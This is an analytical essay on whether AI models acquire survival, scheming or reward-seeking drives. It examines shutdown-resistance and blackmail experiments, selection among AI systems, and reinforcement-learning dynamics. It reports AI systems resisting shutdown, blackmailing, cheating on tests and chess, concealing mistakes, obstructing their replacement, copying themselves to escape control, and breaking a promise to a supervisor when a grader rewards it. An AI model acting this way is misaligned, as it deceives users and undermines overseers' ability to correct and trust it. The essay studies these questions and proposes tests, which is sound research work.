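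The main reply to Barnett and colleagues is that a claim about very capable systems need not hold for weak ones. S.K. points out that no known model could take over or survive without people, so a model that tried to destroy humanity would gain nothing. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of their essay argued similarly that, until systems are very capable, the worrying behaviour may not appear or may be easy to counter.

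This reply is logically sound. Cyclists crossing a bridge safely don't disprove an engineer's claim that it will collapse under a forty-tonne lorry. But if the forecast predicts nothing about weak models, their bad behaviour can't support it either. Yudkowsky and Soares can't discount the friendliness of current models in this way and also present the blackmail as confirmation.

The forecast then rests entirely on its theoretical argument, including linking assumptions about what training produces. Its defenders can still argue for precautions, since a modest chance of extinction may justify a lot of caution, but the severity of extinction isn't evidence that it is likely.

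A good engineer could improve on the bare reply by predicting how far the bridge will sag under a ten-tonne van. We can draw a similar prediction about AI from S.K.'s argument. If models refrain from taking control because they would fail, attempts should become more common as success looks more likely. Researchers can vary how likely success looks in an experiment without building anything capable of taking over the world, but they would have to deal with another of S.K.'s points, that the best models can probably tell when somebody is testing them.

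### Talking apes

Summerfield and colleagues take their title from an earlier search for human abilities in other minds, when several researchers in the 1960s and 1970s taught sign language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird", which seemed to show that she could combine words creatively. But nobody had worked out how often such combinations would occur by chance. When the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded and counted the signs of another chimpanzee, Nim, he found that the longest sequence, of sixteen signs, was a repetitive demand for an orange, and that the trainers were unknowingly prompting Nim.

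Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in research on scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that people did not intend. They say it relies too much on striking anecdotes, often lacks control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as evidence, and too freely describes models as having beliefs and desires. One study reported that models cheated at chess by altering the record of the board. OpenAI's o3 tried to do this in 74% of games, which is hard to dismiss. But the study's definition of cheating also included unexpected moves, which may just be bad moves.

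One proposed check on the shutdown experiments is to test models on a conflict that nobody would consider dangerous. For example, a model is told to recommend one dessert, then learns that another is better, and wavers between the two. This conflict has the same form as "finish the task" against "allow shutdown". If models waver just as often over desserts, the shutdown results show that they handle contradictory instructions badly, and are little evidence of a drive to survive.

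Some work published since the July 2025 critique meets its standards. Rajamanoharan and Nanda included a version without the conflict, and Engels and Nanda compared training runs that differed only in their answers. The 2026 incidents can't establish what the models wanted, but the objection that everything happened in a story doesn't apply to the incidents' effects.

### Experiments that could separate the explanations

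A better experiment would change one thing at a time. In the simplest design, a model has a long task and learns that somebody is about to shut it down. In half the runs the work will be lost. In the other half a backup copy will finish it equally well, so survival is no longer useful. Researchers could cross this with clear or unclear instructions, and with a dramatic or dull story, which gives eight versions in all. The main explanations predict different changes:

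| Explanation | A backup will finish the task | Clear instructions put shutdown first | The story is dull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival as a means to a goal | Resistance falls sharply | Falls if the model puts obedience above its goal | Little change |
| Ambiguous instructions | Falls if the backup resolves the conflict | Falls almost to zero | Little change |
| Role-play | Little change | Little change | Falls sharply |
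| Task persistence | Little change | Falls partly | Little change |

Suppose a model resists shutdown in 60% of runs when its work will be lost, and in 15% when a backup will finish the work. The usefulness of survival would then account for 45 percentage points of the resistance. If the rates were 60% and 57%, it would account for almost none of it, even if the 60% looked alarming by itself. With 500 runs of each kind, chance would rarely produce a gap of ten points or more.

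Researchers should also vary the final goal, preferably through training as well as through the prompt. Thorstad sets out a theorem by Thornley about ideal agents. Under six assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if it stays on will reliably prevent its shutdown, and one that prefers what it expects after shutdown will reliably cause it. Researchers could train one copy of a model to maximise a plant shop's sales and another to minimise its own electricity use. If instrumental convergence is at work, the first should resist shutdown when shutdown would reduce sales, and the second should seek it. If both copies resist, they are probably following a habit or acting out a story.

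To test for inheritance, researchers could repeat the experiment on copies of one model that each learned from a different teacher. If the effect of the backup appeared with every teacher, that would considerably strengthen the drive explanation.

The last step is to repeat the experiment on each new generation of models, using scenarios kept out of the training data. The gap in resistance between runs with and without a backup is a better guide than the overall rate of resistance, because developers can train models to behave well in well-known tests. If the drives strengthen with capability, that gap should widen, and anyone who expects this should predict by how much before the next models come out.

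## Natural selection among AI systems

Omohundro's argument is about what a single system has reason to do. Selection could produce the same behaviour across a population without any system having a reason for it. Suppose an office replaces a few printers every year, starting with the ones easiest to disconnect, and picks the new ones at random. After several years most of its printers will be hard to disconnect, although printers have no goals.

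### Lewontin's conditions and Hendrycks's premises

The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions, and Hendrycks builds his case on them:

- Variation: the members of a population differ in their traits.
- Inheritance: new members tend to resemble the ones they derive from.
- Differences in fitness: some variants spread more than others.

These conditions do not require genes or living things. The printers fail the second condition because the old printers do not influence which new ones the office buys. AI systems meet it easily, because developers make new models by modifying old ones or by training on the old models' answers. Hendrycks counts even a model trained from scratch if it reuses an earlier design and data.

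His argument then runs as follows:

1. Populations of AI systems meet the three conditions.
2. Competition between companies and between armed forces may make selection strong enough to outweigh developers' safety measures.
3. Selection tends to favour selfish traits, and the exceptions found in nature will not protect people from AI.
4. Therefore the most influential AI systems are likely to be selfish.

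The exceptions in premise 3 are cases where animals help relatives, who share their genes, or partners who can return the favour. Hendrycks expects neither exception to help us, because AI systems would have little information in common with people and would gain less from our cooperation as they became more capable.

A set of lecture slides by Hendrycks states the conclusion more strongly: "some amount of misalignment is inevitable" under natural selection. A single chatbot that is too pushy with its users would be enough to make that claim true. The slides also describe the hazard as a matter of degree, so the forecast of catastrophe depends on how strong selection is and what it favours.

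### Two meanings of "selfish"

Hendrycks calls a system selfish if it spreads its own information at others' expense, whatever it intends. He writes that an AI system that automates a task and leaves someone jobless is often behaving selfishly. By that standard, a spreadsheet that puts bookkeepers out of work is also behaving selfishly. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his paper, even calls AI systems selfish if they help people build more intelligent models that happen to be harder to understand.

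This definition makes premise 3 easier to accept but the conclusion less alarming. Elsewhere Hendrycks describes selfish AI systems as having "no motivation to cooperate with humans", and imagines one that pursues selfish goals and anticipates our attempts to contain it. These are claims about motives, and to reach them from the definition he must assume that systems which spread well will come to want to spread, or to want things that conflict with what people want.

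In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich show how far the biological meaning of "selfish" can be from the everyday one. One could say that cocker spaniel genes use floppy ears and soft fur to manipulate breeders into copying them. This is not wrong in the biological sense, but nobody would infer that cocker spaniels are ruthless.

### The Price equation

In 1970 George Price published an equation that separates change due to selection from every other kind of change. Mann (2025), in *The Price Equation Since Price*, explains it with one of Price's own examples, a shopper choosing apples. Suppose a shop has three apples with quality scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, so the average is 0.5. If the shopper buys only the best one, selection raises the average by 0.4, to 0.9. If she first handles all the apples roughly and each loses 0.05, the total rise is only 0.35.

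For each variant *i*, let *p* be its share of the population before selection and *p*′ the share that its descendants have afterwards. Let *z* be the value of some trait, and *z*′ the average value among the descendants. The change in the population's average is then

Δ*z̄* = Σ(*p*ᵢ′ − *p*ᵢ)*z*ᵢ + Σ*p*ᵢ′(*z*ᵢ′ − *z*ᵢ).

In words:

change in the average = change because some variants gained share + change between variants and their descendants.

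The first sum is the effect of selection, and it is positive when variants with more of the trait spread faster. The bruising of the apples belongs in the second sum.

Suppose some companies use 200 AI assistants, 100 each of two variants. The compliant variant hands over its files when a company wants to replace it. The resistant variant stores its work in a form that no other system can read. The trait is the fraction of replacement attempts that an assistant obstructs, which is 0 for the compliant variant and 1 for the resistant one, so the average is 0.5.

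If managers are busy, they may cancel whatever is easiest to cancel. Say they drop 40 compliant assistants and 10 resistant ones. That leaves 60 and 90, or shares of 0.4 and 0.6, and the effect of selection is

(0.4 − 0.5) × 0 + (0.6 − 0.5) × 1 = +0.1.

Resistance has spread, and Hendrycks has this kind of case in mind when he argues that an assistant is more likely to survive if it is inconvenient to switch off.

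But suppose the buyers hate being locked in and test for it before they renew. They drop 10 compliant assistants and 40 resistant ones, and the result is

(0.6 − 0.5) × 0 + (0.4 − 0.5) × 1 = −0.1.

The same equation now describes resistance dying out. It is true by definition and implies that fitter variants spread, but not which variants are fitter. To know that, we have to find out who is choosing among them and what they can see.

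The second sum also affects the result. In the busy managers example, suppose the developer retrains the resistant variant so that it obstructs only 80% of attempts. The second sum is then 0.6 × (0.8 − 1) = −0.12, and average resistance falls by 0.02 overall, even though the resistant variant has gained share. A developer who knows about a bad trait can therefore cancel out selection's effect without changing anybody's buying habits.

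### Family trees of two million models

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) studies 1.86 million real models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. It traces which models developers made by fine-tuning others, meaning training them further, and treats each model's listing, which includes its licence, languages and task, as a kind of DNA.

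Listings were much more similar within a model family than between random pairs of models, so inheritance is easy to detect. Reproduction was also uneven. One IBM model had 18 direct descendants, but only two of those had descendants of their own.

Surprisingly, siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent. Random mutation would produce the opposite. If each child changed one trait in ten at random, it would match its parent on 90% of traits, but two siblings would match on only about 81%. Siblings can be closer to each other only if they tend to change in the same direction, for example if several developers take a multilingual model and each list their version as English only. Such changes belong in the second sum of the Price equation.

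Some of the trends went against some people's wishes. About 15% of fine-tuned models had a different licence from their parent, and the changes were mostly from restrictive to permissive licences. The licence for Google's Gemma models requires developers to pass its terms on to later users, but descendants that switched licences most often moved to ones without that requirement. Documentation also got shorter, with a child model's description on average about half as long as its parent's.

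This is not evidence of selfish AI. People made these changes, and the traits are labels on a web page, which may not reflect how a model behaves. Laufer and colleagues also did not measure whether models with particular traits had more descendants, so their results provide little evidence about what selection favours.

Inheritance is the best-supported part of Hendrycks's argument, and there is evidence that models inherit more than labels. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) found that a model's lineage helps predict its performance, and in the Google DeepMind experiment on blackmail, the student models tended to behave like their teachers.

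### Breeding and domestication

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions but consider these a bare minimum. Using a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, they argue that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. In the most Darwinian cases, offspring differ from their parents in many small ways, they inherit only from those parents, and nobody directs the process. AI development is much less Darwinian, because engineers make large, deliberate changes, companies borrow ideas from their rivals, and people decide which systems to release.

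They suggest that domestication, in which people control reproduction, is a closer comparison. Breeders have selected many kinds of dog for obedience and low aggression, and a dog that attacks people may well be put down before it can breed. Dogs vary, inherit traits and differ in fitness, just as wolves do, but the selection that shaped them has often favoured unselfish behaviour.

On their reading, Hendrycks's argument changes the meaning of "natural selection" halfway through. He uses the broad meaning, which includes breeding, to show that selection applies to AI. But his evidence that selection produces selfishness comes from lions that kill other males' cubs and cuckoos that trick other birds into raising their young, cases where nobody chooses which animals breed. Hendrycks says in an appendix that the distinction between natural and artificial selection has little theoretical importance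 in biology. That is fair for deciding whether Lewontin's conditions hold, but the distinction matters a great deal for predicting which traits will spread.

Domesticated does not mean safe. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill.

Hendrycks also cites historical evidence that competition erodes safety. The program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 followed rules that its engineers could inspect, whereas later, more capable systems learned for themselves in ways nobody fully understands. Boudry and Friederich reply that aviation and nuclear power became much safer even though both industries were competitive. Passengers, regulators and courts punished careless companies. For example, the bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's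 bankruptcy.

These examples show that competition does not always make technology more dangerous. They are less reassuring about AI, as Boudry and Friederich partly acknowledge, because AI has far more uses and engineers understand it less well. AI failures can also be harder for customers to notice. Plane crashes are widely reported, but a company may never find out that its software has been giving it misleading information.

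### When buyers select for appearances

Hendrycks points out that a product can spread by only appearing useful. Suppose a firm is comparing two bookkeeping assistants. One makes five mistakes per hundred invoices and reports all five, while the other makes eight and reports two. A buyer who wants accuracy but judges it by the number of reported mistakes will choose the second. If many buyers do the same, concealment will spread, even though every purchase was deliberate and nobody wanted concealment.

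Boudry and Friederich mainly discuss deception in which an AI system works out what its developers are selecting for and hides its true aims. They reply that such a system must already be selfish, so the argument risks being circular. This is a good answer to concerns about deliberate scheming, but it does not cover the bookkeeping assistant, which can deceive without a hidden aim if it habitually leaves out its mistakes.

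In a 2023 Marginal Revolution post, *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, the economist Tyler Cowen complained that Hendrycks had offered only verbal arguments for such an extreme conclusion. He wanted an explicit model that included two simple facts. First, people, at least for now, copy and recommend AI systems that please them, and few of us look for ruthless assistants. Second, people can set terms that reward good work, as employers do.

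A very small model already shows where the disagreement lies. Suppose that a concealing assistant which nobody catches leaves 1.25 copies each round for every copy that an honest one leaves. Buyers catch it with probability *d*, and when they do, they drop it. Its fitness relative to the honest assistant is then

(1 − *d*) × 1.25.

Concealment spreads if its relative fitness is above 1, which happens when buyers catch fewer than 20% of concealing assistants per round. If they catch 30%, relative fitness is 0.875 and the variant dies out. If firms in a hurry cut back their checks and catch only 10%, relative fitness is 1.125, and a concealing variant that began with 1% of the market would have about 53% after forty rounds.

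The figures are invented, but both sides could try to measure the quantities in the model. Cowen is right that the model should include people's preferences, and Hendrycks is right that competition could reverse the result without changing those preferences, by making checks too slow or expensive. How far anyone can restrain that competition is a separate question.

The improvement from Claude Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 suggests that developers respond to bad behaviour they know about. This is roughly what we would expect from domestication, but it isn't evidence about traits that developers' tests miss.

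### Going feral

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks on one point: if AI systems copied themselves without human supervision and competed for resources over many generations, selfish and domineering systems could well evolve. They call this going feral, as when farm animals escape and breed in the wild.

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned that AI might be approaching this point. Their paper on "evolvable AI", whose abstract appears in The Living Library, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which nobody does. According to HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, they worry even about the breeder scenarios, arguing that breeding has made animals easier to control but that selecting AI systems for intelligence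 will make them better at deceiving people and escaping. They add that any imperfect control favours systems that can get round it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

Boudry restated his case the following month in the Quillette essay *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry had objected that freely available models have no central breeder, only many users and hobbyists who want different things. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, another version of the essay, Boudry answers that people bred most crops and dogs this way. He adds that selection by many breeders is still not blind, and that their varied tastes make it less likely that all AI systems will end up selfish.

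Boudry also compares two computer experiments. In Tierra, small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time without anyone choosing between them, and parasites and deception evolved. In the more recent Darwin Gödel Machine, coding agents rewrite their own code, but an agent's chance of producing offspring depends largely on its scores in programming tests that people selected. He therefore counts the second experiment as breeding.

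His reply about intelligence is less convincing. He points out that chess programs have become far stronger than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves, whereas a company may give an AI agent access to its email and passwords, and permission to spend money.

*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) argues that breeders of complex AI can judge only its outward behaviour, so they may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry responds in *What Does AI Want?* that farmers bred animals for thousands of years knowing nothing about genetics. That is true, but the best AI models, unlike sheep, can probably tell when somebody is testing them.

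Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or broke into other computers to do so. But copying alone is not enough for a feral population to evolve by selection. The copies would also have to differ, pass on their differences, and spread at different rates because of them. Boudry and Friederich treat most computer viruses as a marginal case of evolution because their copies are identical.

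Boudry thinks somebody will probably release such systems one day, by accident or on purpose. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, and notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. However, parasites usually need their hosts alive, while an AI system competing with humans for land or electricity might not need humans at all. Boudry mentions in a footnote that early humans drove several large animals to extinction.

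Other biologists have used evolutionary theory to propose a quite different future. *Between Cooperation and Convergence*, from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, describes work in which Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg suggest that humans and AI could one day function as a single evolutionary individual, much as two ancient microbes merged to form the first complex cells. They regard the idea as speculative.

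### Losing influence without selfish machines

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of their future even if no AI system was selfish or sought power. In their account, competition works mainly on organisations. Companies and governments that hand decisions to AI will outperform and eventually displace those that keep people in charge. The argument has four main steps:

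1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present. That is partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human work.
2. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, that dependence disappears, and so do the wages that people spend.
3. Losses in one area spread to others. Companies that profit from AI can use their money to influence laws and public opinion, and a state that lives on taxes from AI has less reason to listen to its citizens.
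4. People could end up unable to command resources or influence events, perhaps permanently.

Consumer spending is about 70% of the American economy, and pay for labour has stayed near 60% for over a century. Kulveit and colleagues see these figures as a sign of how much the economy still depends on people.

This creates a problem for the domestication argument, because people need money to act as breeders. In the earlier example, buyers who tested for lock-in reduced the resistant variant's share from 50% to 40%, while busy managers raised it to 60%. With the same preferences and the same assistants, the variant's overall share falls to 46% if the careful buyers account for 70% of the market, but rises to 54% if they account for only 30%.

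People might keep their influence in other ways, such as owning shares in AI companies or voting for redistribution. Kulveit and colleagues accept that this could keep people comfortable, but they think people could grow richer while losing influence. The main uncertainty in their argument is how much ownership and law would protect people if the economy no longer needed their labour. History offers little evidence on this, since every past economy needed workers.

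*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of this kind for assuming that technological progress will continue uninterrupted. *Instrumental succession* also considers a gradual transfer of agency to AI, but warns against expecting engineered systems to behave like evolved ones. Kulveit and colleagues' argument does not depend on that expectation.

### Observations that would count

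To test Hendrycks's argument, researchers could look for traits that spread against buyers' wishes. They could ask companies in advance what they want from an AI assistant, then run hidden tests on the leading products for traits such as concealing mistakes or obstructing replacement. A year later, they would check which products had gained customers and which models developers had built on most. If Hendrycks is right, some of the unwanted traits should become more common, especially where competition is fiercest, whereas they should become rarer if the selection works like domestication.

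The comparison would have to be between products of similar ability and price. Otherwise a trait might spread only because a very capable model happened to have it, just as a bad temper might spread among sheepdogs because breeders chose a dog that herded well.

Researchers could also show the test results to a random half of the buyers. If the informed buyers switch to other products, the unwanted trait has been spreading because people could not see it, and publishing such tests would help. If they notice the problem but buy the product anyway because their rivals are using it, that would support Hendrycks's premise about competition.

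The sign of feral evolution is inheritance without human choice. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators cannot act on the difference between breeding and an ecosystem until somebody turns it into measurable thresholds. One possible threshold is a line of AI agents that has copied itself for ten generations, with inherited differences that affect which copies survive and no person choosing the survivors. If such a line became harder to remove each time defenders tried, even Boudry would have to call it Darwinian. If researchers repeatedly let agents compete freely in sealed environments and the helpful ones won, that would count against premise 3 in the setting where it should hold best.

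Testing the theory of gradual disempowerment requires different evidence. If labour's share of income fell from 60% to 30% in a country, Kulveit and colleagues would expect its government and companies to become less responsive to ordinary people. Political scientists already compare what voters want with what governments do. If that match stayed as close for a decade or more after the fall, the theory would have failed an important test.

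## Selection during training

Hendrycks's argument is hard to test in a market, because nobody has a full list of the competing systems and buyers rarely record why they chose one. When developers train a single model by reinforcement learning, they can observe nearly all of the selection. The population is the set of answers the model might give to the training problems. The fitness measure is the reward, which the developers define. The copying rule is the training algorithm, which makes answers that earned a high reward more likely.

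Researchers who know all three can work out which behaviours should spread, then run the training and see whether they do.

### Three rounds of selection

Suppose a model is learning to write programs and earns a reward of 1 for each program that passes its tests. In 10% of attempts the model cheats, writing code that recognises the tests and prints the expected answers. Cheating passes 90% of the time and honest work passes 60% of the time. The simplest model of selection is the replicator equation:

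new share = old share × (reward for the behaviour ÷ average reward).

The average reward starts at 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.63, so the share of cheating rises to 0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 0.63, or 14.3%. Two more rounds work the same way:

| Round | Cheating before | Average reward | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.630 | 14.3% |
| 2 | 14.3% | 0.643 | 20% |
| 3 | 20% | 0.660 | 27.3% |

After ten rounds, the model cheats in about 86% of attempts. Honest attempts become a smaller share of the total even though they usually earn the reward, because their average reward is below the overall average. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives similar dynamics for training in which a computer checks the answers, and concludes that a correct but specialised method can lose out to one that is easier to learn. A behaviour that never occurs keeps a share of zero, however much reward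 it would have earned.

Real training algorithms follow somewhat different equations. In a common one called GRPO, the model attempts each problem several times, and the algorithm compares each attempt with the group's average. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives this approximation for GRPO:

d*L*/d*t* ≈ 2κη*g*π(1 − π).

Here π is the behaviour's share of attempts, *L* is its log-odds, ln(π/(1 − π)), and κη is a constant that depends on the training recipe. The advantage *g* is how far the behaviour's rewards lie above those of the alternatives, in standard deviations.

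In the simple version, the odds of cheating rise by half every round, however rare cheating is. Under the GRPO equation, the factor π(1 − π) makes a behaviour with a 50% share gain log-odds about 25 times as fast as one with a 1% share and the same advantage. The model has to produce a behaviour before training can reinforce it, so a rare habit may still be rare when training ends.

The Beam researchers fitted the constant to one training run, then predicted how much reward the model would gain on parts of its training aimed at different principles, starting from the model after supervised fine-tuning. A behaviour's prevalence at that stage was informative, but reinforcement learning could change that prevalence dramatically, and predictions improved when the researchers also used the behaviour's selective advantage. This was a real test of the equation, because a constant fitted to one run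 could easily have given wrong predictions elsewhere.

### Traits that nobody rewarded

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic questions such as (36 + 22) × 6. Each question came with an answer that another person had supposedly suggested. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. Depending on the run, the suggestion was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time.

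The researchers also tested the models on 512 questions with wrong suggestions. To separate agreement from ordinary mistakes, they compared how often a model picked a particular wrong answer when that answer was suggested and when a different one was. Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed nearly every wrong suggestion.

Soubki and colleagues call this "trait hitchhiking", meaning that a trait spreads because it is common among high-scoring answers, although the reward does not target it. In this experiment, however, agreeing itself improved the score of a model that couldn't do the sum, because the suggestion was right half the time and a random guess among four options is right a quarter of the time.

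Their computer simulation was a purer case, with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. Every answer had a hidden quality that determined its reward. The researchers added a trait that had no effect on the reward but was correlated with quality. The trait spread when the correlation was positive and declined when it was negative.

### An equation that cannot fail

Soubki and colleagues show that the Price equation applies to training. For a trait that is visible in the answers, only the part due to selection remains, because a flattering answer is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it. The equation then becomes

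change in the average trait = Cov(ω, *s*),

where *s* is an answer's score for the trait and ω is its new probability divided by its old one. The covariance is positive if answers with more of the trait tend to become more likely.

In the first round of the cheating example, ω is 1.43 for cheating and 0.95 for honest work. If cheating scores 1 and honest work scores 0, the covariance is 0.1 × 1.43 − 0.1 = 0.043, which matches the rise from 10% to 14.3%. The equation is an identity that holds for every training run, because ω already includes the new probabilities.

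An estimate of the covariance can still be wrong. Nobody can list every answer a language model might give, so the researchers sampled answers from the old version and calculated how likely the new version was to give them. The change they predicted from this closely matched the change they measured in fresh answers from the new version. This result is useful for monitoring unwanted traits during training, but it doesn't confirm any theory about which traits will spread. The Beam equation is easier to prove wrong because it makes a forecast without using the new probabilities.

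### Three motives for the same behaviour

A model may follow suggestions out of habit or because it has worked out that doing so will score well. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) explain why training may not separate these two cases. They argue that any computation inside an AI system that influences the system's behaviour gains influence to the extent that the behaviour it causes leads training to strengthen it.

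Suppose one of the tests for a programming task is faulty, so that only wrong code can pass it. Three kinds of motivation would lead a model to write the wrong code:

- Fitness-seekers want to gain influence over the model's later behaviour, or want something that closely causes this, such as reward. Reward-seekers are the best-known kind.
- Schemers want something they can get only after training, such as long-term power, and earn reward in order to get that far.
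- Kludges are mixtures of narrower motives and habits, such as making tests pass, that together earn the maximum reward.

All three write the same code, so the code has a likelihood ratio of 1 between any two of them. They could behave very differently after release. A schemer would try to gain power, while a reward-seeker might keep doing whatever it expected a grader to like. A kludge might do almost anything, depending on its components. A model that did exactly what its developers intended would fail the faulty test and get less reward than any of the three.

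To predict which motivation will appear, we also need to know which ones were likely before selection began. Mallen and Shlegeris discuss several considerations that support different predictions. A very large number of long-term goals would lead to scheming, which favours schemers if counting arguments work. But a schemer has to reason about why reward is useful, and training may favour motives that need less computation. Pre-training on human writing also has a substantial influence on current models. Until somebody measures how strong these effects are, a forecaster can emphasise whichever one supports their forecast.

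The kludge hypothesis is particularly hard to test. Mallen and Shlegeris acknowledge that a large enough collection of motives, each active only in certain situations, can describe any behaviour. The hypothesis can therefore be tested only if someone lists the motives beforehand.

Developers can sometimes distinguish between a model's possible motives by credibly offering it a high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker should accept, even if the developers then retrain it. A schemer that wants to be released has reason to refuse. Developers who keep only the models that refuse might therefore select for schemers as well as for models with the intended motives.

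The behavioural selection model also leaves out some possible causes of a model's motives. The original account mentions path dependence, where early training limits what can happen later. For example, a model that lost reward for a clumsy cheat might never try a subtler one that would have worked. Mallen later regretted not saying more about reflection, in which an AI system thinks about its own aims and changes them, and suggested it might be the main source of AI motives. He also expects culture to matter more once AI systems can share memories and learn from one another over long periods. Much of what people want comes from culture, and we could not predict it from the conditions in which our ancestors evolved.

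### More varied training

Kludges do best when training is repetitive. If developers use only a few kinds of reward, a model can learn a separate habit for each. A general strategy may still work in new situations where those habits fail.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework that describes the training pressures that make traits more or less common. Teun van der Weij and colleagues want measurements to replace the mostly verbal arguments about why models become misaligned, so that developers can deal with the pressure responsible. They checked the framework across several training pipelines and models.

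The framework predicts that, with the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking. Future training runs could show this to be wrong, whereas splitting a past change into parts, as the Price equation does, can be just bookkeeping.

An invented example shows why this might happen. Each environment has a habit suited to it, which starts out 100 times as common as a general strategy that works in every environment. Both earn the same reward, and each training update multiplies the weight of whatever it reinforces by 1.05. Training divides 150 updates equally among the environments. With one environment, both grow equally, so the habit stays 100 times as common. With two, 75 updates reinforce each habit and all 150 reinforce the general strategy, which cuts each habit's lead to 2.6 to 1. With ten, the general strategy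 ends up about seven times as common as any habit.

The toy model in *Physics of RL*, posted in March 2026, leads to a similar hypothesis. Even if reward-seeking starts out less likely, enough extra variety can make it dominant. The boundary between the two outcomes is roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales, so offsetting each tenfold drop in the starting probability takes about the same multiple of extra variety. A commenter on *Physics of RL* added that thinking explicitly about reward may help a model discover better ways of earning it, which would give reward-seeking a further advantage.

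All this assumes that what a model learns in one environment carries over to the others. If it carries over only slightly, variety gives a general strategy much less of an advantage. The calculation also applies to any general strategy, including honestly trying to do what the user wants. Varied training with accurate rewards might favour that strategy just as much, so to predict reward-seeking we must also assume that it earns at least as much reward as other general strategies. That assumption is more plausible when the tests are faulty.

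### Changing a model's beliefs about its grader

A reward-seeker should change its behaviour if it comes to believe that the grader rewards something different. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) used this idea to test successive stages of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run, before any safety training.

They fine-tuned two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers. One copy learned that the automatic grader preferred one style of Python code and that OpenAI's leadership preferred another. The other copy learned the reverse. Suppose the first copy uses the grader's preferred style in 80% of its programs and the second uses that same style in 30%. The grader gap is the difference, 50 percentage points. A model that followed the leadership instead would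 have a negative gap.

Telling a model in a prompt what the grader wanted would have been easier, but the model might have suspected a test. The researchers needed a second authority because a model might infer that its users wanted whatever the grader wanted, and follow the grader for their sake. In early trials with a single authority, the researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership. When it read that EU law favoured a certain style, it concluded that the leadership would want to comply, and adopted that style.

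The summary *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) reports that researchers checked the method on three models they had trained to please users, the grader or the leadership. On short Python tasks, the measurements identified the right authority each time. The researchers also tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on tests. The cheating version had an average grader gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. A second cheating model, which had learned the habit less strongly, differed far less from the original.

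For o3, the average grader gap across 14 coding evaluations tended to grow as training continued, while the gaps between other pairs of authorities changed comparatively little. This counts against the explanation that later versions were better at absorbing the documents, since better absorption should have changed those gaps too.

In another test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. The documents described either a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who valued honesty, or the reverse. The share of runs in which the model broke its promise was as follows:

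| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before the extra documents, the late version had already broken its promise at close to the 87% rate. It became honest when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty, and might stop being honest if there appeared to be no grading.

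These results are much better evidence of reward-seeking than cheating alone, because a model can cheat out of habit without representing a grader. But the trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others, and the tests were about coding, where training gives a model many clues about how it will be graded. The method also doesn't distinguish a model that values reward for its own sake from a schemer that wants reward as a means to something else, because both would follow the grader while it had power over them.

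### An attempt that found no effect

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. The effect did not appear. This counts against the claim that such training makes every model a reward-seeker, but not against the finding about o3.

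The difference may arise because o3's training was longer or more varied, or had more exploitable rewards. The earlier version of o3 had only a small gap in the promise test, so the effect may appear late in training. Olmo may also have been less able to work out what a grader was or what it would reward. The difference could also come from the measurement. Højmark and colleagues found that in some environments their models seldom recalled the beliefs they had implanted, and a model cannot act on a belief it does not recall.

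The stages before reinforcement learning may matter too. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* measured how often Olmo models mention that somebody may be testing them. The rate was about 1% during pre-training, rose during supervised fine-tuning, fell sharply during training on human or AI preferences between answers, and rose again during reinforcement learning. It roughly doubled between two versions that differed only in that one had about three more weeks of reinforcement learning. Training therefore affects how often Olmo mentions tests, but a model can detect a test without adjusting its behaviour for the grader.

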